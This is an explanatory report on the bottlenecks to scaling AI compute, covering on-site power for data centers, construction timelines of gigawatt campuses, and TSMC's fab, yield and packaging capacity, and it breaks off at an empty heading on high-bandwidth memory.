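Gas engines have benefited most from the shortage of turbines. They use pistons, like car engines, and each produces 0.5 to 20 MW. Utilities buy few of them, so data centers face less competition. They are also easier to make in larger numbers. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. By September 2026, 22 manufacturers had won off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use over 500 engines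 of 4.25 MW each.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders, and Google plans to install 900 MW of its cells in Wyoming. Fuel cells emit much less nitrogen oxide than turbines or engines, and they don't need boilermakers or pipe welders, who are scarce. But at a site that relies on fuel cells, ordinary circuit breakers may not react to a short circuit. A spinning generator puts out five to ten times its normal current during a short circuit, which trips the breakers, while fuel cells, solar panels and batteries supply only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs.

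Solar panels with batteries need no fuel. Crusoe, a data center developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, or about 40 hours without service. Supplying 1 GW continuously would take 4 GW of panels, if they average a quarter of their rated output, and about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours of darkness or weak sun. That is roughly 250 times the battery capacity of the Nevada site, and a cloudy week would require more. For now, batteries are more useful as a supplement to gas. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, said in July that its data center clients installed about half as much battery power as gas power.

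### Nuclear power

Restarting a closed reactor is much quicker than building one. In September 2024 Constellation Energy announced that it would reopen an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft. It expected to spend about $1.6 billion and finish in 2028, and later moved the target to 2027. NextEra and Google announced a similar plan to restart the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in early 2029. These two plants and Palisades in Michigan would together provide a little over 2 GW. Very few other closed US reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so restarts will help individual companies but add little to the national power supply.

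A reasonable guess is that new US reactors will supply AI with a gigawatt or two in the early 2030s and much more only after the middle of that decade. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners built at the Vogtle plant took about a decade, started up in 2023 and 2024, and together provide about 2.2 GW. Small reactors should be faster to build once factories make them in series, but that has not happened yet. Under a 2024 agreement, Google and Kairos Power aim to have a first small reactor running by 2030 and about 500 MW by 2035. Chinese builders typically finish a large reactor in five to six years, so a Chinese AI developer could get power from new reactors sooner.

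A company can also buy power from a reactor that is already running. Amazon has contracted for 1,200 MW beside the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, with supply reaching the full amount by 2032. Such deals leave less power for the grid unless someone builds a replacement.

### How much on-site power has loosened the limit

SemiAnalysis argues that on-site ("behind-the-meter") generation is already solving the power problem. In June 2026, its analysts forecast that on-site plants would supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. In the report's title, they raised the possibility that the total could pass 40 GW by that year. By September, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, excluding projects that developers had only announced. About 20 GW of those orders came from the second quarter.

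Much less on-site power is running than the 75 GW companies have ordered. Holbrook and colleagues put the US computing equipment that runs on on-site power at about 3 GW, which they describe in one place as already operating and in another as expected by the end of 2026. The 3 GW counts computing equipment, while the 75 GW counts generating capacity, and a site without a grid connection needs more generating capacity than its computers use. The Shackelford County campus has over 2.1 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, and Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans 2.45 GW for 1.3 GW. At those ratios, the 75 GW of orders could support roughly 40 to 50 GW of computing equipment, so the 3 GW is about 6% to 8% of what the orders could support.

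The economic case for on-site power is strong. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, and that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year, at gross margins above 90%. The plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. That revenue figure is probably generous for most developers, and it doesn't account for the tens of billions spent on the chips and the building. But at a tenth of that revenue, the plant would still pay for itself in about 200 days, and waiting three years for the grid would cost far more than $5 billion. SemiAnalysis sells its order data to the industry and predicted this boom early, so it has some interest in the boom continuing, though its analysts describe the obstacles in detail.

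Air permits are the most awkward. Under federal rules, the usual kind of on-site gas plant needs a full review if it could emit over 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The review includes modeling and public comment and can take a year or more. The threshold is lower in areas with dirty air, such as 25 tons in Dallas and Houston. At a fairly clean rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a 259 MW plant running all year would emit about 250 tons, and a 1 GW plant would emit nearly four times as much. Developers therefore split up their plants or promise to run them for fewer hours.

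Project Jupiter tried this approach and failed. Its developer applied for two plants, each with emissions just under the limit. New Mexico's regulators found that caps so close to the limit were not enforceable in practice. The developer lowered the caps, but the state received more than 7,000 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer dropped the turbines and chose fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%, but in August the state's supreme court paused the new permit application. Getting generators quickly does little for a site without a permit and fuel, and the project's gas pipeline is also late. It was due in August 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

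Permits can also be quick. A Texas regulator approved a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a fee of $900. But the approval required no tenant, financing or gas contract, so it is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant.

Reliability is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. An off-grid plant needs spare generators to match that, which raises its cost, but many AI developers now accept lower reliability. Meta designs many of its AI data centers for 99% availability, without backup generators, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Sudden swings in load are harder to tolerate. AI training can change a site's power consumption by tens of megawatts several times a second, which strains turbine shafts. xAI had to add 150 MW of batteries at its Colossus 1 site to smooth out these swings.

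Some competitors can finance a plant more easily than others. Lenders want the developer to have a customer on a long contract before they lend, customers want a credible schedule before they sign, and the developer cannot offer that schedule until it has money for equipment deposits. xAI avoided this problem by building its own plant, probably with its shareholders' money. Smaller developers often cannot do the same, although specialist firms now sell on-site power under long contracts.

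Data centers that leave the grid still need transformers, switchgear and skilled workers for their on-site plants. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the data center boom will leave the United States 288,000 workers short in 2027. Gas engines need electricians and mechanics, so an on-site plant competes for staff with the data center being built beside it.

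## How fast can a large data center be built?

A developer that has arranged its power still has to construct buildings and install electrical and cooling equipment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), got 100,000 AI chips running in 122 days, but large campuses usually take one to four years to reach a gigawatt.

### Stages and overlaps

In the SemiAnalysis report *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros (2026) timed the stages of building a conventional 50 MW data center. The table gives their range for each stage except chip installation, which is based on CoreWeave's experience.

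| Stage | Usual time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12 to 13 months | Design work and equipment orders |
| Site: grading and foundations | 4 to 6 months | Factories make wall panels and equipment rooms |
| Shell: frame, walls and roof | 2.5 to 4.5 months | Factories finish and test the equipment rooms |
| Electrical and cooling plant | 7 to 11 months | Engineers test each system as crews finish it |
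| Testing of the whole building | 3 to 8 months | Crews fit out the next building |
| Chip installation | Weeks to three months | Crews fit out the next building |

At the midpoints, construction takes about 22 months from groundbreaking until the building is ready for servers. Builders normally need permits before they can start, which brings the total to almost three years. A bigger campus needn't take longer if enough crews can work on several buildings at once. SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite, looked at 138 US projects due in 2025 and found that very large campuses often finished as quickly as smaller ones. In SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), the median build was five months shorter than in the company's older planning figures.

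Much of the time saved comes from moving work into factories, where workers can wire an electrical room while crews at the site pour its foundations. SemiAnalysis estimates that a developer who moves as much work as possible can finish construction in 12 to 18 months. Fitting out a conventional building takes about 12,000 hours of site work per megawatt, so 1 GW needs roughly 6,000 people working for a year. Factory-made units reduce the site work to about 4,500 hours per megawatt.

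Testing is harder to shorten. Manufacturers can test each power unit in the factory, but engineers can test the grid supply, generators and batteries together only at the site, where they simulate failures to check that the backup systems take over. Some developers finish in six to nine months partly by testing less, which leaves more faults to appear once the chips are running.

Simpler buildings also shorten construction. QTS, a data center developer, took about 11 months to deliver a single-story, steel-framed building for a 420 MW phase of its campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. At its Prometheus campus in Ohio, Meta put up fabric-covered halls that the industry calls tents. Eight were standing by April 2026, nine months after Meta announced them, whereas the first five permanent buildings there had taken two to three years. But a tent speeds up only the shell, which is one of the shorter stages.

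### Opening in phases

A data center campus can start computing long before it is complete, because each building can have its own power and cooling equipment. Crusoe began building the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in spring 2024. The campus has eight buildings, each designed for about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, it had 130,000 H100e running in late September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. It reached its full planned size, about a million H100e, by late November. By then, the early buildings could have done as much computing as the finished campus does in four months.

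Developers have a strong financial reason to open in phases. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that an Nvidia cluster costs about $30 million per megawatt, spread over five years of use. A month of idle chips therefore wastes about $500,000 per megawatt, or $500 million per gigawatt. A training run that needs the entire campus still has to wait for the last building, but the developer can use the first ones to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

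### How long gigawatt sites take

Epoch AI tracks the construction of large US campuses by three milestones. Construction starts when satellite images or local permits first show land clearing or building work. A site first operates when there is evidence of an electrical load. Without that evidence, Epoch assumes a site starts operating 150 days after builders finish the roof, provided that power and cooling equipment is in place. The last milestone is 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling as well as computers. All these dates are approximate because clouds can block satellite views, sharp images are infrequent and permits are sometimes filed late. Some first-operation dates may also be too early, since SemiAnalysis allows 13 or 14 months, much longer than 150 days, for fitting out and testing a conventional building, although large developers overlap these stages with work on the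 shell.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. No site had reached 1 GW by then, so the end dates were all forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second large site in the Memphis area.

Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW during 2026. Its estimates a year later of the power available to computers at each site (IT power) allow a rough check of that forecast. The table converts IT power to facility power using Epoch AI's standard ratios, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners. The dates when sites passed 1 GW are estimated from the growth in their compute.

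| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | About 1.2 GW; probably passed 1 GW by late March |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February 2026 | About 1.3 GW; passed 1 GW after early April, probably around July |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, as a borderline case | About 0.8 GW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Unclear |
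| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | About 1.2 GW; passed 1 GW after late May |

New Carlisle was therefore about two months late. Colossus 2 was about five months late, which would make its build time around 17 months instead of 12, still very fast. Prometheus is hard to judge because Epoch AI credited it with 760,000 H100e in May but left it off its list of the five largest sites in late November. Epoch AI has presumably revised its estimate or changed how it counts the campus.

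Dates further in the future have slipped more. Epoch AI had forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027. The first phase was running by mid-April, but Epoch AI now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

### Colossus 1 and slower sites

Colossus 1 set the record for construction speed. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others told the company that the build would take 24 months, but the company finished in 122 days and doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92. These counts leave out some of the work, because the expansion was complete 276 days after groundbreaking, 62 days more than the two periods combined. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, dates the purchase of the site to December 2023, about nine months before the first 100,000 chips were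 running.

The site was a closed Electrolux appliance factory, so it already had a floor, walls and a roof. By the SemiAnalysis midpoints, that saved about eight of the usual 22 months. xAI then fitted out and tested the data center in four months, work that usually takes more than a year.

xAI also avoided waiting for the grid. The factory had only an 8 MW connection, and in July 2024 the city utility agreed to raise it to 50 MW and later 150 MW. xAI built its own substation in 97 days for $24 million and brought in gas turbines. The regional power authority approved the 150 MW supply only in November, two months after the cluster started. According to Epoch AI, xAI may have installed turbines before it had permits for them. Fortune (2024) reported that city officials approved the project so quickly that some residents were alarmed.

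Other developers can copy parts of this method, but a gigawatt campus needs far more space and power than most empty factories have. xAI kept much of its speed at Colossus 2, which reached 200 MW in six months. Similar clusters from Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

Work on Colossus 1 and Stargate Abilene began at about the same time. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e running a year before Abilene's first building opened, but by late 2026 Abilene had about a million H100e, compared with 280,000 at Colossus 1. Crusoe built Abilene on open land and needed over 9,000 workers at the peak, whom it attracted partly by raising wages 30%.

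Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is slower. Epoch AI's records of the site begin in December 2024, and it expects the first chips to run there in January 2028. Meta has agreed to pay the utility Entergy to build and run a power plant for the site, which probably accounts for much of the wait. Epoch AI forecasts that Hyperion will open with about 3.7 million H100e, more than three times the compute of any site today.

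### The largest site

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for compute has grown faster, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. Colossus 2 had more compute, with 1.11 million H100 equivalents compared with New Carlisle's 0.82 million. The order by power is uncertain because Epoch AI's figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. Another edition of Epoch AI's list ranks Colossus 2 first.

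Current plans would not keep up this pace. If the record kept doubling every ten months from 1,037 MW, it would reach about 3.6 GW by May 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so a fast builder could still add a larger one. Developers can also expand their total compute by building more sites of the same size.

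### How many projects slip

Developers announce far more capacity than they build, just as they request far more power than they need. They originally said that nearly 600 US projects, totaling over 30 GW, would open in 2026, but by April SynMax thought only about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, were likely to. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late, according to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline also estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction, which news outlets turned into a claim that developers had delayed or canceled half of the year's capacity.

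Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis rejected that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They wrote that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They argued that most of the missing capacity had never been realistic, because its developers had no customer, equipment or grid agreement. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other firms build to lease.

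They are probably right about the announcements, and SynMax's fall from 30 GW to 10 GW fits their argument. But sites under construction also fall behind schedule. In April the Financial Times used SynMax's images to report that 40% of the AI data centers due in 2026 were at risk of delay, including major projects for Microsoft and OpenAI that would be more than three months late. The companies denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Delays of that size would match those at New Carlisle and Colossus 2, but they could leave an industry forecast unchanged if the forecasters had already allowed for them.

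The firm's forecasts for a single site can still change quickly. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus with the late gas pipeline, to have no power until 2029. Three months later, others at the firm expected it to have full power by mid-2028.

Some delays come from inexperience. DataOne, which had never built a US data center, promised the cloud company Nebius a 50 MW building in New Jersey within four months. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the shell. The building took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast.

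Skilled labor is a more general problem. Electricians do 30% to 40% of the work on a data center, and Bontigui and colleagues expect the worst shortages in states such as Texas and Ohio. Equipment also causes delays, since switchgear can take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Large developers order early and store what they buy, as QTS does in about 7 million square feet of warehouses in Kansas. A smaller company may have to wait until it signs a customer to order.

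Local opposition has grown quickly. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 US states had filed bills to freeze data center construction, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted freezes. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. Knuhtsen and colleagues considered these measures unimportant for 2026 because they covered places with few serious projects, such as Maine, which had less than 5 MW planned. They also observed that developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote and move it to a friendlier county. But they wrote in June, before data centers lost nearly all of November's local ballot votes. Local opposition threatens the sites that developers will need for 2028 and later more than it threatens buildings under construction.

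Financing has been less of an obstacle for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. But it expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at that rate.

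The forecasts disagree partly because they cover different sets of projects. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online. That could be true even if nearly all the capacity under construction opens, a few months late. A rival may also take over a site that another company gives up. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026).

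### What outsiders can see

Large data centers produce so much heat that their cooling units stand outside or on the roof, usually near rows of backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI's analysts look for this equipment in satellite images, then estimate a site's power from the number and size of the cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But they first estimated an implausible 1.5 GW for a single Fairwater building in Wisconsin because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another.

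Before any work is visible, permit applications often give the planned number of buildings and the size of the generators, and sometimes the owner. Free satellite images, which arrive roughly every three days, are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Analysts buy more detailed images to count cooling fans, and sometimes use thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running.

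How much warning construction gives depends on how the data center is built. At Abilene, land clearing began more than a year before the first chips ran. Colossus 1 required no land clearing or new shell that could be photographed. xAI announced the project in June 2024, and the first 100,000 chips were running three months later.

Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Data centers below 100 MW are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Many governments publish fewer permits than US counties do, but Epoch AI has studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which it estimates has 7% of Colossus 2's compute.

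Satellite images can't show who is using the chips, and cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret. An outsider may therefore have a good estimate of a site's size without knowing how its capacity is divided. Epoch AI, for example, lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of the Fairwater sites, but the images don't show each company's share.

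## How long does it take to make more AI chips?

TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build. Raising its output to the planned level takes another one to two years. A fab started in late 2026 would therefore reach its planned output between late 2029 and late 2031. Chipmakers can add smaller amounts of output within about a year by getting more out of their existing fabs.

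### From permit to full output

A fab needs a large plot of land with little ground vibration, about five million gallons of water a day, and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. It also needs special permits for many of its chemicals and gases. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued that these permits were an underrated reason US fabs took so long to build.

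Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, estimates that a leading-edge fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to construct, about three times as much as a conventional 1 GW data center. The fab's clean room, where the air is filtered to keep dust from landing on wafers and ruining chips, typically covers 40,000 square meters.

The building accounts for only $4 billion to $6 billion of a total cost above $20 billion, and most of the rest pays for about 2,000 production tools. Each tool needs around 50 connections for power, water, gases and exhaust, so installers have to make about 100,000 in all.

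The hardest tools to obtain are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns by projecting light onto a coated wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print finer lines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each one ships in 40 freight containers. If a chip design needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer and one machine makes 50,000 exposures a month, each machine can support 2,500 wafers a month. A fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month would then need 12 machines.

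Chipmakers order their machines long before the building is ready. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* warned that toolmakers had backlogs worth billions of dollars, so a company that finishes its building early may not get its tools any sooner. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks because TSMC plans its capacity with toolmakers well in advance. An analyst on the call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. In October Huang acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, according to the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. TSMC has probably secured its machines by ordering early, so companies that order late would face the longest waits.

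Engineers then have to qualify the fab. They install and adjust each tool, run test wafers, and compare the results with those from a working fab. Customers test chips from the new line before accepting them. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, so equipping and qualifying it will take at least 18 months.

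Early output from a new manufacturing process contains many faulty chips. Yield, the fraction of chips that work, depends on the size of the chip and on how many serious defects each square centimeter of wafer contains. A simple approximation is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

About 60 AI processor dies of 8 square centimeters fit on a wafer. With 0.3 defects per square centimeter, the yield is 9%, or about five good dies per wafer. Cutting the defect density to 0.1 raises the yield to 45%, or 27 good dies, so the same fab makes five times as many AI processors with the same tools. The same improvement would raise the yield of a 1-square-centimeter phone chip only from 74% to 90%. Actual AI chips have higher yields than these estimates because designers include spare circuits and manufacturers can switch off faulty parts. TSMC has largely solved this problem in Arizona, where Wei said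 in January that defect density almost equaled Taiwan's (TSMC (2026)).

Companies often announce "volume production" well before customers receive many chips. TSMC's 2-nanometer (2 nm) process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but it made up no measurable share of the company's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 3% in the second and 8% in the third. Names like 2 nm, 3 nm and 5 nm label successive generations of chip technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

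### The months a wafer spends in production

A leading-edge wafer typically spends three to four months in the fab. It goes through more than a thousand steps, as machines repeatedly add a thin layer of material, print a pattern, etch it and clean the surface. Packaging and testing bring the total to the five to seven months given in the first section. This is consistent with TSMC's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, when it held 82 days of inventory, much of it presumably half-finished wafers.

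By Little's law, a fab that completes 30,000 wafers a month and takes three and a half months to process each one has about 105,000 wafers in progress at any time. It can speed some up by moving them to the front of the line at each tool, but the others then wait longer.

Long production times slow improvements in yield. An engineer who changes an early step can measure some effects within days, but may need months to learn whether the finished chip works. A company with several fabs running the same process learns faster, because it can copy a fix from one to the others.

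### Why published construction times differ

Published estimates of how long a fab takes range from 19 months to nearly five years. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes.

| Estimate | Period counted | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | Permits and design to the end of construction | 19 months | 38 months |
| VerWey, fabs built 1990–2020 | Start of construction to start of production | 654 days (21 months) | 736 days (24 months) for the whole of the Americas |
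| VerWey, 2010–2020 only | The same | 642 days (21 months) | 918 days (30 months) |
| Tom's Hardware, on TSMC | Groundbreaking to start of production | About two years | Nearly five years for the first Arizona fab |

VerWey studied about 635 fabs on new sites worldwide and found that they took 682 days to build on average. The average for the Americas was 736 days, but recent US fabs have taken longer. New US fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s, when 55 were built, and 918 days in the 2010s, when 22 were built.

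Exyte's figures, in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, include permits and design, which VerWey left out, but probably exclude tool installation and trial production. Exyte allows 13 months for construction in Taiwan and VerWey counted about 21 months until production, which leaves eight months for tools and trials. The same comparison for the United States, using VerWey's figure for the 2010s, leaves six months. Both are much less than the 18 months or more that TSMC needs for these steps at its second Arizona fab. VerWey's sample includes many simpler fabs, which have fewer tools to install.

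Exyte's table also shows that US construction begins eight months later than in Taiwan, because permits and design take longer, and then lasts 11 months longer. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz explained that Taiwanese crews work around the clock and know the job so well that they need fewer detailed drawings. Finishing 35 million hours of work in 13 months takes about 16,000 full-time workers, compared with about 9,000 over 24 months. A US law now exempts some fabs from federal environmental review, but faster permits can remove less than half of the 19-month gap.

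The figure of nearly five years for TSMC's first Arizona fab seems too long for the period it describes. TSMC announced the fab in May 2020, started construction in 2021 and began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. That is about four and a half years from the announcement but only about three and a half from the start of construction. Tom's Hardware blamed the slow pace on labor problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. TSMC executives told Nikkei that they now know which local contractors to use, and the company hopes to approach its usual two years. It has already moved the start of production at its second Arizona fab up from 2028 to 2027.

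These averages probably understate how fast an established chipmaker can expand. VerWey excluded extensions of existing sites, which Samsung and TSMC often build. An extension can share land, utilities, staff and suppliers with the existing fab.

### Faster ways to get more wafers

The quickest way to increase output of a scarce type of chip is to convert lines that make an older type. TSMC is converting some 5 nm lines to 3 nm because the two processes can share many tools. It also makes small gains by running its fabs more efficiently and uses spare tools on 7 nm and 5 nm lines to help process 3 nm wafers.

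*TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on Taiwanese press reports, reports that TSMC could make 120,000 to 130,000 3 nm wafers a month at the end of 2025. TSMC expected to reach 180,000 by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, about 70% more than at the end of 2025. None of the new 3 nm fabs that TSMC has announced opens before 2027, so the extra 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 must come from existing buildings.

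Each additional 10,000 wafers a month can supply about 1.6 million accelerators a year, if a wafer yields 27 good dies, as in the example above, and an accelerator uses two. Not all of the increase goes to AI, because phones and other products also use many of TSMC's 3 nm wafers.

Each line converted to 3 nm stops making 5 nm chips. Nvidia makes its Blackwell chips on a version of the 5 nm process and its newer Rubin chips on 3 nm, so a loss of older AI chips offsets part of the gain in newer ones. The loss looks modest so far. Based on the revenue shares TSMC reports, 3 nm revenue rose from about $9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $15 billion in the third, while 5 nm revenue stayed near $13 billion. Higher prices may account for some of this.

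New spending takes much longer to increase supply. In January, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Wei expected this to add almost nothing to supply that year, only a little in 2027, and substantially more in 2028 and 2029.

Switching to another manufacturer isn't quick either. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, but a chip designed for one company's process needs extensive changes to work on another's. Wei estimated that a customer needs two to three years to learn to use a new process fully, and another one to two years to ramp up after approving the product. TSMC has an interest in making this sound difficult, but Nvidia and Apple have kept their main products at TSMC despite the shortage.

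Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, would face the same delays if it had to develop its own process. But by October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, provided TSMC ran the factory. That could save years of learning, though someone would still have to finish the building and obtain the tools.

### TSMC's expansion in late 2026

Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction, according to 张's transcript, but the summary in the same article gives nearly 25, as does 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026). The company plans 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, a total of 18 or 19, which fits the lower number better.

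Four new fabs will make 3 nm chips, which are especially scarce:

| Fab | Volume production expected |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (announced in April 2026) | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (announced in October 2026) | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Kumamoto, Japan | 2028 |

TSMC decided to build the second Tainan fab because of strong demand, and has not disclosed its size or cost, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). TSMC plans to start production there 15 to 20 months after the October announcement, which is less than Wei's two to three years. For the other Tainan fab, the gap was about 9 to 14 months, so TSMC must have begun work before announcing it, and may have done the same this time. Anyone who counts two to three years from each announcement would therefore predict too late a date for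 the new chips.

The number of fabs under construction overstates how much capacity will arrive soon. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70% to 80% for advanced processes. The advanced-process share would pay for one or two complete 2 nm fabs a year. TSMC can have nearly 20 plants under way because some are cheaper packaging plants, construction takes several years, and the budget is rising, with an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027 in a Bloomberg survey.

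Because a fab building costs much less than its tools, a company can shorten the wait for later capacity by putting up several buildings early and equipping each one when demand is clearer. It then avoids the two or more years of permits and construction, although it still has to wait for tools.

TSMC plans to be similarly flexible in Arizona. In July it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion to $265 billion, which could eventually pay for 10 fabs and two packaging plants. It gave no completion date, and Wei said the pace would depend on the market.

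TSMC is wary of building too much. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts could not all be true together. He asks cloud companies for evidence that AI earns money, and TSMC sends staff to check progress on US data centers and their power supply, so that its chips won't sit in storage. As of October, he was satisfied with what they had found. In January, cloud companies had told him that they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. They were negotiating for more chips at the time, so they had reason to play down their own delays.

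TSMC also expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and 정 reports a rise from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 110,000 by mid-2027. The next process, A14, should enter volume production in 2028. Wei said developing a new technology, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, longer than his estimate for a fab because it includes the research.

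### Advanced packaging

Making more wafers doesn't produce more AI chips unless there is enough capacity to package them. In CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method, the processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries data between them. Advanced packaging needs less precise equipment than wafer fabs do, but it requires its own clean rooms and tools and has its own yield problems. For example, large packages bend as they heat up, which can break connections.

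Packages are also growing. Engineers measure them in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 8.6 square centimeters. TSMC now makes five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and 14-reticle versions. By area, a standard round wafer has room for 16 five-reticle interposers but only five 14-reticle ones. A larger package holds more processors, so computing power per wafer need not fall much, but large rectangles waste more of a round wafer. TSMC is building a pilot line for a method that uses rectangular panels instead. In April, Wei expected production a couple of years later.

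TSMC spends 10% to 20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items, or $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026. Its plans include packaging plants in Arizona, which would let US customers have their chips both made and packaged in the US. TSMC had applied for permits for the first of these plants by January. Taiwanese press reports say the company is also considering capacity for 260,000 wafers a month of CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, by the end of 2028. In the meantime, other firms can do some of the packaging, and TSMC already sends some of the work to specialist companies.

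### High-bandwidth memory

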